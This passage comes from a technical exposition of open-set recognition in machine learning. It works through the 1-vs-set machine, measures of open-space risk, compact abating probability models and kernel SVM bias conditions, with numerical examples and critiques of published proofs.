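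Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, object that the openness of a problem is usually unknown. An experimenter who holds out four digits knows how many classes are missing from training, but the designers of a deployed system do not. Geng and Chen also criticise using one threshold for all known classes, because the classes may be distributed quite differently in the feature space.

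The rule also depends on which classes count as targets, which is ambiguous. If all ten digits counted, the openness in the digit test would be 23% and the threshold would be 0.11 instead of 0.07. In their multi-class tests, Jain and colleagues applied the rule to every method that produces probabilities, so it gave PI-SVM no special advantage over those methods. But all of them used a threshold based on the composition of the test, so their scores may be higher than they would be without that knowledge.

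Jain and colleagues defend the threshold with Chow's theory of rejection. They write that the best threshold depends on the penalties for errors and refusals and on the prior probabilities of known and unknown classes, which in practice would come from domain knowledge. For their experiments, they assume that all classes are equally common and say they therefore set the threshold to the prior probability of an unknown input.

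This defence has two weaknesses. First, the rule does not compute the quantity that is supposed to justify it. With ten equally common digits, four of them unknown, the prior probability of an unknown input is 0.4, while half the openness is 0.07. Second, the same paper notes that Chow's proof of optimality does not hold in open-set recognition, so his work can motivate using a threshold but cannot show that this one is best.

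The reliance on domain knowledge is easier to accept. Scheirer and colleagues also wrote in 2013 that "only the user can predict the openness of the problem", and the operator of a door camera may have a rough idea of how many strangers pass it. A rough idea may be enough when the number is large. With 12 known people, a guess of 100 people in total gives a threshold of 0.27, and a guess of 1,000 gives 0.42, so a tenfold error moves the threshold by 0.15. Errors matter more when the number is small, since an operator who expects no strangers gets a threshold of zero and rejects nobody.

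Scheirer and colleagues also expect openness to approach 100% in almost any unconstrained real-world problem, so the threshold would approach 0.5 whatever the number of unknown classes. The user would no longer have to estimate anything, but the rule would become a fixed cutoff set by the factor of 0.5, which the argument from priors does not justify.

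## The 1-vs-set machine: adding a second plane to a linear classifier

The raccoon in the running example is on the dogs' side of the SVM's boundary, but so far beyond the dogs that it scores higher than any of them. To reject it, Scheirer and colleagues add a second plane behind the dogs, parallel to that boundary. The classifier accepts an input only if it falls in the slab between the two planes. They call this the 1-vs-set machine. The "set" is the training data from the known classes.

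Before the 1-vs-set machine, Costa and colleagues had moved the single plane of an SVM, usually towards the positive class, by an amount that minimised the training error (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016, *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*). Cevikalp and Triggs had used a slab to enclose the positive data in object detection. The 1-vs-set machine positions both planes by weighing training errors against open space.

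### Placing the planes

Because the planes are parallel, an input's position relative to both depends only on its score f(x) = w·x + b. The method can therefore treat the training examples as points on a line, however many features they have. It has five steps:

1. Train a linear SVM on the positives alone (the one-class version) or on the positives and the known negatives (the binary version).
2. Score every training example, including the negatives in both versions, and sort the scores.
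3. Put the near plane, A, at the lowest positive score and the far plane, Ω, at the highest, so that the slab just contains the positives.
4. Move either plane to the next score inwards or outwards if this lowers the sum of the slab's risk and the training error, and repeat.
5. Adjust both planes by amounts that depend on two user-set parameters, called pressures.

A new input gets the label "dog" if its score lies between the planes or on one of them.

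The 1-vs-set machine is designed for linear scores. With an RBF kernel, the scores of remote points approach the bias term instead of becoming very high, so a second plane adds little.

Scheirer and colleagues estimate that the procedure could run in time proportional to the number of training examples. Their first release was much slower and took weeks in a comparison with other methods, so the lab at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs later wrote a new version.

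### The slab risk

Step 4 needs a risk that is easy to compute. For a slab, thickness can stand in for volume, because inside a large ball of fixed size the accepted volume is roughly proportional to the thickness. Scheirer and colleagues define the slab's risk as

R_slab = (δ_Ω − δ_A)/δ⁺ + δ⁺/(δ_Ω − δ_A) + p_A ω_A + p_Ω ω_Ω.

Here δ_A and δ_Ω are the positions of the two planes along w, so their difference is the slab's thickness. The constant δ⁺ is the thickness needed to contain all the positive training examples.

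The first term, the overgeneralisation risk, is proportional to the slab's thickness and represents the danger of accepting unknown classes. The second, the overspecialisation risk, grows as the slab becomes thinner and represents the danger of rejecting new dogs. Without this second term, the thinnest possible slab would always have the lowest risk. If t is the thickness divided by δ⁺, the two terms add up to t + 1/t. This sum has its minimum of 2 at t = 1 and rises to 2.5 if the thickness is doubled or halved from there.

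The last two terms concern the margin spaces ω_A and ω_Ω, which are the areas of open space around each plane. The pressures p_A and p_Ω weight these areas. The paper describes the margin spaces in words but gives no formula.

Scheirer and colleagues write that the overspecialisation term pushes the planes outwards if no known negatives fall inside the initial slab. But the two thickness terms balance at t = 1, so they cannot move the planes outwards by themselves. The training error is also at its lowest there, because the slab contains every positive and no negatives. Any outward movement must therefore come from the margin terms or from step 5.

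### An example with eight scores

Suppose four dogs score 1, 2, 4.2 and 5, and four birds score −2, −1, 4.4 and 4.7. An SVM that allows violations can leave a few birds on the wrong side. The dogs' scores span δ⁺ = 4, and the initial slab runs from 1 to 5, accepting all four dogs and two birds.

The paper uses the inverse of the F-measure as the training error, which simplifies to

1/F = 1 + (birds accepted + dogs missed) / (2 × dogs accepted).

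For the initial slab this is 1 + 2/8 = 1.25. Setting λ to 1, as in the paper's experiments, and leaving out the margin terms gives these totals:

| Slab | t | t + 1/t | 1/F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (initial) | 1 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| −1 to 5 | 1.5 | 2.17 | 1.38 | 3.54 |
| 1 to 4.7 | 0.925 | 2.01 | 1.50 | 3.51 |
| 1 to 4.4 | 0.85 | 2.03 | 1.33 | 3.36 |
| 1 to 4.2 | 0.8 | 2.05 | 1.17 | 3.22 |

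The slab from 1 to 4.2 has the lowest total of all 28 slabs that begin at one of these scores and end at another. It excludes both birds, but also the dog at 5. A search that moves one plane by one score at a time and keeps only improvements never finds this slab, because the first step inwards, to 4.7, excludes the dog but still accepts both birds. That step raises the total to 3.51, so the search stays at the initial slab. The paper calls its search greedy, and a greedy search can get stuck this way.

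The best slab also depends on λ. At λ = 0.5, the initial slab would have the lowest total, 2.625, compared with 2.633 for the slab from 1 to 4.2.

### The pressure parameters

The search leaves each plane exactly on a training score, and step 5 moves it off that score. For the near plane, the printed formula gives an offset of (p_A − ½) times the gap to the next lower score, but the offset's starting point is unclear. The most natural choice is the middle of the gap. A pressure of 0 then leaves the plane where it was, and a pressure of 1 moves it to the next score. In the example, the near plane is at 1 and the next score is −1, so a pressure of ½ puts the plane at 0, which is the SVM's boundary.

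On this reading, the paper's default near pressure of 1.6 would move the near plane to −2.2 and accept the birds at −1 and −2. Measuring the offset from the plane itself gives −1.2, which still accepts the bird at −1. Yet Scheirer and colleagues report that results were typically better when the near plane was stricter than the usual SVM margin, so the printed formula may differ from what their software does.

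In the common case where no training score lies beyond the far plane, the plane moves outwards by p_Ω × δ⁺, where the far pressure p_Ω is 4 by default. If the search in the example stays at the initial slab, the far plane moves from 5 to 21. With the near plane still at 1, the slab is now five times as thick as the dogs' range, and the sum of its two thickness terms has risen from 2 to 5.2. An unknown animal that scores 20 would count as a dog, but one that scores 998 would not.

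Scheirer and colleagues defend the looser far plane by arguing that new dogs are likely to lie slightly beyond the known ones, while unknown negatives are more likely to fall close to the near plane. They add that any far plane is stricter than an ordinary SVM, which in effect has its far plane at infinity. This is true, but step 4 keeps the slab thin, and step 5 can undo much of that.

### The 2013 experiments

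The first tests of the method date from 2013 and use hand-designed image features, so they are now mainly of historical interest. For object recognition, Scheirer and colleagues trained the classifiers on Caltech 256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. They took the positive test images from the same collection but the negative ones from the much larger ImageNet, because a classifier can learn the peculiarities of one collection's negatives and then score well without recognising the object.

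The positives come from Caltech 256 in both training and testing, so any systematic difference between Caltech 256 and ImageNet may make the ImageNet negatives easier to reject. All the classifiers were tested on the same images, but some may have benefited from this more than others.

The paper's two "open universes" consisted of randomly chosen classes. In the universe of 88 classes, each classifier was trained on 70 positive images and on 14 negatives from each of five other classes, then tested on 30 positives and 435 negatives. The universe of 212 classes was harder, with each classifier trained on 30 positives and on five negatives from each of six other classes, then tested on 30 positives and 6,330 negatives. Each class served as the positive class five times, with different random selections of images.

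Scheirer and colleagues used a paired t-test on the F-measures to check whether the average difference between two classifiers on the same tasks was larger than expected by chance. The 1-vs-set machines were significantly better than ordinary linear SVMs at the 5% level in all comparisons but one. The binary version also outperformed the SVMs with RBF kernels in all comparisons but one.

These results favour the second plane, but the SVMs ran with their software's default settings, including the value of γ in the RBF kernel. A tuned RBF SVM might have done better. The t-tests also do not show how large the improvement is. The paper plots F-measures for the 25 of the 88 classes on which the 1-vs-set machine scored highest. The binary 1-vs-set machine beats the linear SVM on all 25, but this selection favours it. The one-class version did better than the binary version on 27 of the 88 classes.

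Another test reduced the number of negative classes in training from 30 to 3, which raised the published openness from 42% to 82%. The F-measures of all three binary classifiers fell as openness rose. At 82%, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false positives than the linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than the RBF SVM.

The relative size of those reductions depends on the number of negative decisions. One pass through the 88 classes produces 88 × 435 = 38,280 negative decisions, so the reductions would be 21% and 27% of the total. If this test used five passes, as the main comparison did, there were 191,400 negative decisions, and the reductions are about 4% and 5%.

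The comparisons with SVMs do not separate the effect of adding the second plane from the effect of moving the first. Scheirer and colleagues came closest to separating them when they varied one pressure and held the other at its default. The F-measure changed with the position of the far plane and dipped when that plane was somewhat too loose.

### Face verification with 12 known people

The face test with up to 82 impostors used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of named people. The 12 known people were those with at least 50 images, and each person's classifier trained on 35 positive and 35 negative images.

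With no impostors, the 1-vs-set machine and the linear SVM had similarly high F-measures. As impostors were added, the 1-vs-set machine scored much higher than the SVM, and the difference was significant at every level of openness above zero. This held for both methods of converting photographs into vectors, one with 3,776 features and the other with 86,400.

Part of the widening gap may come from the F-measure, because adding negatives alone lowers it. For the classifier in the earlier calculation, which accepts 75% of positives and 1% of negatives, the F-measure falls from about 0.81 to 0.56. For one that accepts 2% of negatives, it falls from about 0.76 to 0.42. The gap between them roughly triples, although neither classifier's ability to reject unknown people has changed. The 1-vs-set machine would still be more accurate than the SVM, but the growing gap does not show that its advantage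 grew with the number of unknown people.

### A later test on text

Fei and Liu (2016) tested the 1-vs-set machine with its default settings on newsgroup posts and Amazon product reviews in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*. They compared it with a linear one-vs-rest SVM that rejects documents whose highest class probability is too low, using the F-measure averaged over classes.

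The 1-vs-set machine far outperformed the SVM when most topics were unknown, scoring 0.678 to the SVM's 0.246 with two of ten newsgroup topics known. The SVM scored higher with five known topics, 0.722 to 0.671, and with all ten, 0.828 to 0.567. The last comparison is somewhat unequal because Fei and Liu switched off the SVM's rejection for that test, while the 1-vs-set machine still used its planes.

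The 1-vs-set machine scored higher than the SVM in only six of the 21 settings with at least one unknown class, so the advantage that Scheirer and colleagues found on images did not carry over to most of these text tests. Different pressures might have improved its results, since the defaults came from image experiments.

### What happens to open space

A slab accepts much less space than a half-space, but how much this helps depends on whether the accepted space is measured as an absolute amount or as a share of the whole. In two dimensions, a slab is a strip. A strip 4 units wide through the centre of a disc of radius 100 covers an area of about 800, or 2.5% of the disc. In a disc of radius 1,000, it covers about 8,000, or 0.25%.

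In any higher dimension d, the slab's volume inside a ball of radius R grows like R^(d−1), while the ball's volume grows like R^d, so the slab's share also tends to zero. Scheirer and colleagues cite this result and conclude that the slab has zero risk in their shell model, which treats the space between a ball around the data and a much larger ball as open.

However, they had calculated the half-space's risk by dividing the accepted open volume by all the accepted volume. By that measure, the slab's risk also tends to 1 as the outer radius grows. If the data fill a disc of radius 10, which contains about 80 units of the strip's area, then about 90% of the accepted area is open space at an outer radius of 100, and about 99% at 1,000.

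The slab also fails the finite-risk criterion of 2019, which uses the ratio of the accepted volume in open space to the accepted volume near the data. With two or more features, the slab covers an infinite volume of open space and a finite volume near the data, so the ratio is infinite. Geng and Chen object that the slab still occupies infinite space, and Fei and Liu call the method weak for this reason. Mendes Júnior and colleagues do not list the method among those with a bounded accepted region.

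| Measure, as the outer radius grows | Half-space | Slab | Bounded region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted share of the large ball | About one half | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |
| Open share of the accepted volume (2013 ratio) | Tends to 1 | Tends to 1 | Stays below 1 |
| Accepted open volume divided by accepted volume near the data (2019 ratio) | Infinite | Infinite | Finite |

A slab can have a tiny share of the ball and still be infinite because moving along the planes, at a right angle to w, does not change the score. With 3,780 features, there are 3,779 independent such directions. An animal that differs from a dog only in these directions gets the dog's score and the label "dog", however far it is from the training data. The second plane rejects the raccoon only if the raccoon's score is too high.

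### The effect of many features

The share of the ball is the measure most favourable to the slab. If unknown inputs were spread evenly through a sufficiently large ball, the slab would accept almost none of them, while a half-space would accept about half. But the ball must be much larger when there are many features. For a thin slab near the centre of a ball in a large number of dimensions d, the share is approximately

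(thickness / R) × √(d / 2π).

The share falls to 1% when R is about 100 × √(d / 2π) times the thickness. This is about 2,450 times the thickness for the 3,780 features of the object experiments, and about 11,700 times for the face vectors, which have 86,400 features. In two dimensions, where the exact figure is easy to calculate, 64 times is enough.

Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any given plane through its centre. In a ball of radius R in d dimensions, the typical distance from such a plane is about R/√d, or R/61 for 3,780 features. A slab through the centre of a ball whose radius is 16 times the slab's thickness therefore contains about 95% of the ball. The shell model's limit of zero is mathematically correct, but with this many features it applies only to inputs extremely far from the data. At moderate distances, a slab near the centre may reject few evenly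 spread inputs.

### Learning both planes together

In 2016, Fragoso, Scheirer and colleagues, in *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine*, replaced the greedy search with a single optimisation problem. Their method trains only on positives, whereas even the one-class version of the 1-vs-set machine uses known negatives to place its planes. With m training examples it solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/ν₁m) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ₁ + (ε/ν₂m) Σᵢ ξ̄ᵢ + ερ₂

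subject to ρ₁ − ξᵢ ≤ w·Φ(xᵢ) ≤ ρ₂ + ξ̄ᵢ, with ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξ̄ᵢ ≥ 0.

The first half is the ordinary one-class SVM, with ρ₁ as the lowest accepted score. The second half adds a highest accepted score, ρ₂, and a penalty ξ̄ᵢ for each dog whose score exceeds it. The parameters ν₁ and ν₂ control the slab's size, and ε sets the weight of the upper plane. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global, and a solver cannot get stuck the way the greedy search did in the example with eight scores.

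Fragoso and colleagues tested it on the 26 capital letters, training one classifier per letter and treating the other 25 letters as unknown classes. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. With a linear kernel, the median over the letters was 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the ordinary one-class SVM. With an RBF kernel, the medians were 0.39 and 0.07.

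Like the 1-vs-set machine, the linear version accepts a slab of infinite volume. With an RBF kernel, the planes are flat only in the space to which Φ maps the inputs, and the score w·Φ(x) approaches zero far from the training data. If ρ₁ is greater than zero, the classifier therefore rejects every input that is far enough from that data.

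## Compact abating probability: scores that fall with distance from the data

The one-class slab SVM with an RBF kernel rejects remote inputs because its score falls to zero away from the training data. Two years earlier, Scheirer, Jain and Boult had built a general model on the same behaviour in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*. Their model uses class-membership scores that decrease, or abate, as a point moves from the known data towards open space. A classifier that accepts the points whose abating score exceeds a threshold is a compact abating probability (CAP) model. "Compact" describes the accepted region and, in a finite-dimensional feature space, means that the region is bounded and includes its own edge.

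An upper bound makes the idea precise enough for a proof. Let d(x) be the distance from a point x to the nearest training example of the class. A non-negative score M is abating if

M(x) ≤ A(d(x)),

where A is a function of distance that never increases and tends to zero as the distance grows. The score itself may rise in places. If the dogs in the training data form two groups, it can fall on the way out of one group and rise again on the way into the other, as long as it stays below the bound.

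The same A must hold in all directions at once. Suppose a score is 1 in the curved strip where x₂ lies between x₁² and 2x₁², and 0 elsewhere. Every straight line from the origin eventually leaves the strip for good, so the score drops to 0 in each direction. But the strip extends infinitely far, so the score is still 1 at points arbitrarily far from the origin, and no single A can bound it in all directions.

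### Why a threshold limits the accepted region

The central theorem is that a threshold on an abating score limits open-space risk. The classifier is trained on N examples and accepts x when M(x) > τ.

1. Choose any threshold τ above zero. Since A tends to zero, there is some distance R with A(R) ≤ τ.
2. Take a point x that is R or more from every training example. Since A never increases, A(d(x)) ≤ A(R).
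3. Then M(x) ≤ A(d(x)) ≤ A(R) ≤ τ, so the classifier rejects x.
4. Every accepted point is therefore within R of some training example. The accepted region fits inside N balls of radius R, so it is bounded, and its volume is at most N times that of one ball.

Any positive threshold, however low, confines the accepted region to within some finite distance R of the data, though R may be very large. If the classifier accepts some volume near the data, the 2019 ratio of accepted open volume to accepted volume near the data is therefore finite.

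Zero open-space risk requires a higher threshold. In the 2014 version of the definition, open space begins at a distance r from the training examples. If τ ≥ A(r), the proof holds with R = r, so the accepted region stays inside the balls of radius r around those examples. The classifier then accepts no open space, and its risk is zero provided it accepts some points.

That last condition matters because nearly any score has a threshold with zero risk if the accepted region can be empty. For example, a softmax probability cannot exceed 1, so a classifier with a threshold above 1 rejects every input. An abating score differs because every positive threshold bounds the accepted region, including thresholds low enough to accept the dogs.

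Bendale and Boult point out that the CAP condition is sufficient but not necessary for a bounded region. For example, a score that is 0.9 near the dogs and 0.1 everywhere else never approaches zero, but a threshold of 0.2 still leaves a bounded region. A threshold of 0.05 would accept the whole space.

### The one-class SVM with an RBF kernel

For the one-class SVM, the bound A has a simple formula. With an RBF kernel its score is

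f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where training makes the weights αᵢ non-negative and makes them sum to 1. No training example is closer to x than d(x), so none of the exponentials is larger than exp(−γd(x)²). The score is a weighted average of these exponentials, which gives

f(x) ≤ exp(−γd(x)²).

If f(x) > τ, then exp(−γd(x)²) > τ as well. Taking logarithms shows that some training example lies within

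√(ln(1/τ)/γ)

of x. With γ = 1 and τ = 0.01, this distance is 2.15. To keep it within r = 1, the threshold must be at least exp(−1), or about 0.37.

With a single training example, the bound is exact and the accepted region is a ball. The open-space risk is then easy to compute. For γ = 1 and r = 1 it depends on the threshold and the number of features as follows:

| Threshold | Radius of the accepted ball | Risk with 2 features | Risk with 10 features |
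|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 0.78 | 0.9995 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 0.37 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

All four regions are bounded, but with 10 features a ball only 27% wider than the permitted one already has a risk of 0.91.

With several examples the bound can be very loose. Suppose ten dogs lie along a line, 10 units apart, each with a weight of 0.1. They are too far apart to add to each other's scores, so each scores about 0.1, and the threshold of 0.37 would reject them all. A much lower threshold is enough here, because the score one unit from a dog is only about 0.037. Any threshold between 0.037 and 0.1 accepts all ten dogs and no open space.

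The user does not usually set this threshold by hand. In a one-class SVM the threshold is ρ, which is learned in training along with the weights. With an RBF kernel ρ is positive, so the region is always bounded. *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) likewise credits the RBF kernel with bounding the open space that such classifiers label as known. But ρ depends on the training examples and on ν, which sets how heavily rejected dogs count. It does not depend on r, so it may well be lower than the threshold for zero risk.

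The size of the region depends much more on γ than on the threshold τ. Lowering τ from 0.01 to 0.000001 extends the distance from 2.15 to 3.72, while dividing γ by 100 instead extends it to 21.5.

This kind of score later served as the first stage of W-SVM. A binary SVM with an RBF kernel needs a separate analysis because its score includes a bias term that does not decrease with distance.

### Which familiar classifiers qualify

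A kernel density estimate places a bump of probability on each training example and averages the bumps. With Gaussian bumps, the estimate is the one-class SVM's score with equal weights, multiplied by a constant, so the region where it exceeds any positive threshold is bounded. The constant depends on the number of features and the width of the bumps, so a threshold of 0.01 on the density isn't comparable with a threshold of 0.01 on the SVM's score.

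Nearest-neighbour classifiers qualify if they have a distance cut-off. Without one, they give every point in the space the label of its nearest training example. A cut-off at distance c limits the accepted region to the balls of radius c around the examples, and the open-space risk is zero if c is no larger than r.

The bound does not guarantee that a nearest-neighbour classifier performs well. Scheirer, Jain and Boult report that CAP models improved open-set recognition for several algorithms. But in *The Extreme Value Machine*, Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) tested classifiers on 15 known letters and up to 11 unknown ones. As they added unknown letters, a nearest-neighbour classifier with CAP probabilities deteriorated much faster than W-SVM. Both had abating scores, so the difference must come from something else, such as how well each separates the known letters from their closest neighbours.

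A Gaussian mixture, which models a class as a sum of bell-shaped densities, also qualifies if each density has some width in every direction. The densities are centered on fitted means instead of training examples. But there are finitely many means, each a fixed distance from the data, so the mixture's density still tends to zero far from the data, and every positive threshold gives a bounded region.

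A threshold cannot always bring the risk to zero. Suppose the dogs lie evenly on a circle of radius 3 and the model is a single round Gaussian centred on that circle's centre, which is open space if r = 1. The density is highest at the centre, so any threshold that accepts a dog also accepts the centre. A threshold at the dogs' own density accepts the whole disc of radius 3, and the part within radius 2 is open space, so the risk is 4π/9π, or about 0.44. Raising the threshold shrinks the disc from the outside, which removes the space near the dogs first. The risk therefore rises, reaching 1 when the disc's radius falls to 2.

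### Which classifiers do not

Linear scores fail because they rise without limit in half of all directions. Softmax probabilities can fail even when their ingredients abate. The nearest class mean classifier, which represents each class by the average of its training vectors, shows how. One version computes the probability of class c as

p(c | x) = exp(−½‖x − μ_c‖²) / Σₖ exp(−½‖x − μₖ‖²),

where μ_c is the mean of class c and the sum runs over all known classes. The numerator is a good abating score, since it falls to zero away from the mean. But the denominator falls to zero as well, and the ratio need not.

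Suppose a single feature has a mean of 0 for dogs and 2 for frogs. An input at 0 has a dog probability of 0.88. At −100, the dog probability is within 10⁻⁸⁷ of 1, because the frogs' numerator has shrunk much faster than the dogs'. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore reject an input at the dogs' mean and accept the one at −100.

Bendale and Boult trace the problem to normalisation, which assumes that the known classes are the only ones. Normalisation also makes a threshold hard to interpret if the system gains classes over time, because each new class changes the denominator and so the probabilities of all the others.

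Adding a "background" class trained on assorted negatives does not fix linear scores either. Far out in a direction u, the class with the largest w·u has the highest score. For the background class to score highest in every direction, its weight vector w_b would have to satisfy w_b·u > w_y·u for each known class y and every u. But if the inequality holds for u, it fails for −u, so there is always a direction in which some known class outscores the background, no matter how many negatives the training data include.

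A reject option is therefore not evidence that the region a classifier accepts is bounded. Bendale and Boult give another example, a convolutional neural network that rejects some inputs by thresholding its outputs but does not manage open-space risk.

### Adding abating scores together

Bendale and Boult wanted to use more than one abating score at a time. Their first theorem concerns a weighted sum of CAP models for the same class,

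M(x) = c₁M₁(x) + … + c_ηM_η(x),

with every weight cⱼ between 0 and 1. For any permitted risk δ ≥ 0, there is a threshold τ* at which the open-space risk of M is at most δ.

The published proof uses a threshold τⱼ for each model at which that model alone has zero risk, and sets τ* to the smallest of these. The next step is the claim that the combined region lies inside the union of the separate regions. This claim holds if each score is set to zero below its own threshold before the scores are added. If the raw scores are added, the smallest threshold is too low.

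With a single training point, a dog, at the origin and r = 1, the scores exp(−‖x‖²) and exp(−‖x‖²/4) have zero-risk thresholds of 0.37 and 0.78. If both scores have weight 1, their sum at a distance of 2 is 0.02 + 0.37 = 0.39. A classifier that uses the 0.37 threshold therefore accepts a point at twice the allowed distance. Even the 0.78 threshold is too low, since the sum at a distance of 1.2 is 0.93.

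A safe choice is the weighted sum of the separate thresholds,

τ* = c₁τ₁ + … + c_ητ_η.

If M(x) exceeds τ*, the sum of the thresholds τⱼ, at least one Mⱼ(x) must exceed its own τⱼ, so x lies in a region with no open space. In the example, τ* is 0.37 + 0.78 = 1.15, and the sum of the scores falls to that value at a distance of 1. The theorem therefore still holds, but with a different threshold.

Bendale and Boult add that the result holds for the maximum of several models and extends to products. They need the maximum for a classifier with several known classes, because it accepts an input if at least one class accepts it.

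### Transforming the features first

The other theorem is about classifiers that transform the features before they measure distances. Its assumptions are specific:

- The transformation T is linear and turns n features into m.
- The open space O lies inside a ball of radius r_o in the original feature space.
- The transformed open space O′ consists of the points T(x) for all x in O.
- M′ is a CAP model in the transformed space, and the score of an original input is M(x) = M′(T(x)).

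The conclusion is that there is a constant ε such that if M′ has an open-space risk of at most δ with respect to O′, the risk of M in the original space is less than εδ. ("Less than" has to become "at most" when δ is zero, since no risk is negative.)

When T is invertible, it multiplies all volumes by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the two risks are equal. Rotating or stretching the feature space therefore leaves open-space risk unchanged, provided that open space is transformed in the same way.

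A projection is more difficult because it discards n − m dimensions. The proof uses the ball to limit how far the accepted region can extend in the discarded directions. The accepted open volume in the original space is then at most the accepted open volume in the transformed space times (2r_o)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, so it is zero whenever the volume in the transformed space is zero.

We can test this argument on a small case in which the original space is a plane, T(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and one dog example lies at the origin. The score exp(−x₁²) with a threshold of 0.78 accepts values of x₁ between about −0.5 and 0.5. These values form a short interval on the line but an infinitely long vertical strip in the plane. The point (0, 1,000,000) maps to 0 and so gets the highest possible score. With more features, the strip becomes a cylinder that is unbounded in every discarded direction. The 1-vs-set machine has the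 same weakness, and only the outer ball makes the accepted volume finite.

The claim about zero risk also has a problem. Let r = 1 and r_o = 10. The point (0, 5) is in open space in the plane, but it maps to 0, the same value as the dog. Every accepted value of x₁ is the image of some point in open space, so O′ covers the whole accepted interval. The transformed risk is therefore 1 at any threshold that accepts something, and the theorem's condition cannot hold for a small δ.

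O′ would more naturally mean the points more than r from the projected dog. The transformed risk is then zero, because the accepted interval extends only 0.5 to either side. But the strip's risk in the plane is about 0.90, and it rises to 0.99 if r_o is 100. So with a projection, either no useful classifier meets the theorem's condition or the theorem's conclusion is false.

Bendale and Boult acknowledge part of the problem, writing that their bounds are generally not tight and that the original risk may grow exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions if the transformed risk is above zero. With r_o = 10, each discarded dimension multiplies the bound on volume by 20.

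Whether the discarded directions matter depends on the inputs. A projection may usefully remove only noise, such as variation in lighting. But a designer must choose the projection using only the known classes. A projection chosen to separate dogs from frogs may discard the direction in which dogs and raccoons mainly differ, and so map raccoons onto dogs. The theorem covers only linear transformations, so it does not apply to the non-linear features that neural networks learn.

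### The nearest non-outlier classifier

Bendale and Boult designed the nearest non-outlier classifier (NNO) around these two theorems. It is for open-world recognition, in which people label the inputs that the system rejects and the system then learns them as new classes. NNO represents each known class i by its mean μᵢ, as the nearest class mean classifier does, but replaces the softmax with the score

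fᵢ(x) = C × (1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμᵢ‖ / D).

W is a matrix, learned from the first set of classes, that reduces d features to m. D is a cut-off distance, which the paper writes as τ, and C is one divided by the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius D. The score is highest at the class mean and falls linearly to zero at distance D. NNO gives an input the label of the class with the highest score, which is the class with the nearest mean. If no score is positive, it labels the input "unknown".

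For example, suppose that D is 5 and that after the transformation the dogs' mean is at (0, 0) and the frogs' at (6, 0). An input at (2, 0) scores 0.6 × C for dog and 0.2 × C for frog, so NNO labels it a dog. An input at (0, 40) is more than 5 from both means, so NNO rejects it. Adding a raccoon class later only requires computing the mean of some labelled raccoon vectors, and W and D stay the same.

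Bendale and Boult include C to make the score integrate to 1, like a probability density. But the tent integrates to 1/(m + 1), because its average height over the ball is that fraction of its peak. This error doesn't affect the labels, since C is the same for every class.

*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes NNO as generalising the CAP model, using a threshold to reach zero open-space risk. Such a threshold may exist in the transformed space, but Bendale and Boult do not use it. They hold out some training classes as unknown and choose the D with the best F-measure among the values that keep at least 90% recall, which gives D = 5,000. The tents are also centred on class means, so the example of the dogs on a circle applies here. If a mean is more than r from every training example, any D above zero accepts some open space around that mean.

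The experiments used photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes, half of them known and half unknown. In one series, the system began with 50 known classes and grew to 200. NNO was about as accurate as the nearest class mean classifier when the test contained no unknown classes, and much more accurate when it contained 100 or more. In the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, NNO's accuracy was almost 74% higher in relative terms.

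Much of that gain may come from having a reject option. The nearest class mean classifier always picks a known class, so it is wrong on every unknown image, and about half the images in the largest test were unknown. The 1-vs-set machine is a better comparison because it can also reject inputs, but it accepts slabs of infinite volume. It was slightly more accurate than NNO with 50 known classes and less accurate with 200, so the bounded region did not give NNO a consistent advantage.

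Rudd and colleagues criticise NNO for ignoring how the examples of a class are distributed around their mean. A compact class and a widely scattered one get the same cut-off, which may be too loose for the compact class and too strict for the scattered one. They also found that NNO depends heavily on the measure of distance. On features from a neural network, it worked reasonably well with Euclidean distance but rejected nearly every test image when they switched to cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

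## When a kernel support vector machine accepts a bounded region

A one-class SVM with an RBF kernel has an abating score, so every positive threshold gives it a bounded positive region. The binary SVM, which trains on dogs and on known negatives, can use the same kernel, but it adds a bias term:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

Far from the training data, the score tends to b, so the sign of b determines the label of every distant point. Mendes Júnior and colleagues built an open-set classifier on this observation. They show that the positive region is bounded when b is negative and unbounded when b is positive.

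### Proof of the bias condition

Let P be the total weight of the positive support vectors (the sum of their αᵢ), and suppose that b is negative.

1. Let d be the distance from a point x to the nearest positive support vector. Each positive support vector adds at most its weight times exp(−γd²) to the score, and the negative ones only lower it. Hence f(x) ≤ P exp(−γd²) + b.
2. If the classifier accepts x, then f(x) > 0, so P exp(−γd²) > |b|.
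3. Taking logarithms gives d < √(ln(P/|b|)/γ).

Every accepted point therefore lies within a fixed distance of some positive support vector, so the positive region fits inside finitely many balls. If P is no larger than |b|, the classifier accepts nothing. The bias acts as a threshold, like τ in the one-class SVM, because the score is positive only when the weighted sum of kernels exceeds |b|.

When b is positive, let N be the total weight of the negative support vectors and d the distance from x to the nearest of them. Then f(x) ≥ b − N exp(−γd²). If N is less than b, the classifier accepts the whole space. Otherwise, it accepts every point farther than √(ln(N/b)/γ) from all the negative support vectors, so the rejected region is bounded.

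The proof works for any kernel that is never negative and falls to zero with distance. Mendes Júnior and colleagues give the rational quadratic kernel, c/(c + ‖x − x′‖²), as another example. It falls much more slowly than the RBF kernel. The sign of b determines only whether the accepted region is finite, so the same b can leave a far larger region under the rational quadratic kernel. With P = 1 and b = −0.000001, the proof limits accepted points to a distance of 3.72 under an RBF kernel with γ = 1, but to about 1,000 under the rational quadratic kernel with c = 1.

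### A dog at 0 and a bird at 2

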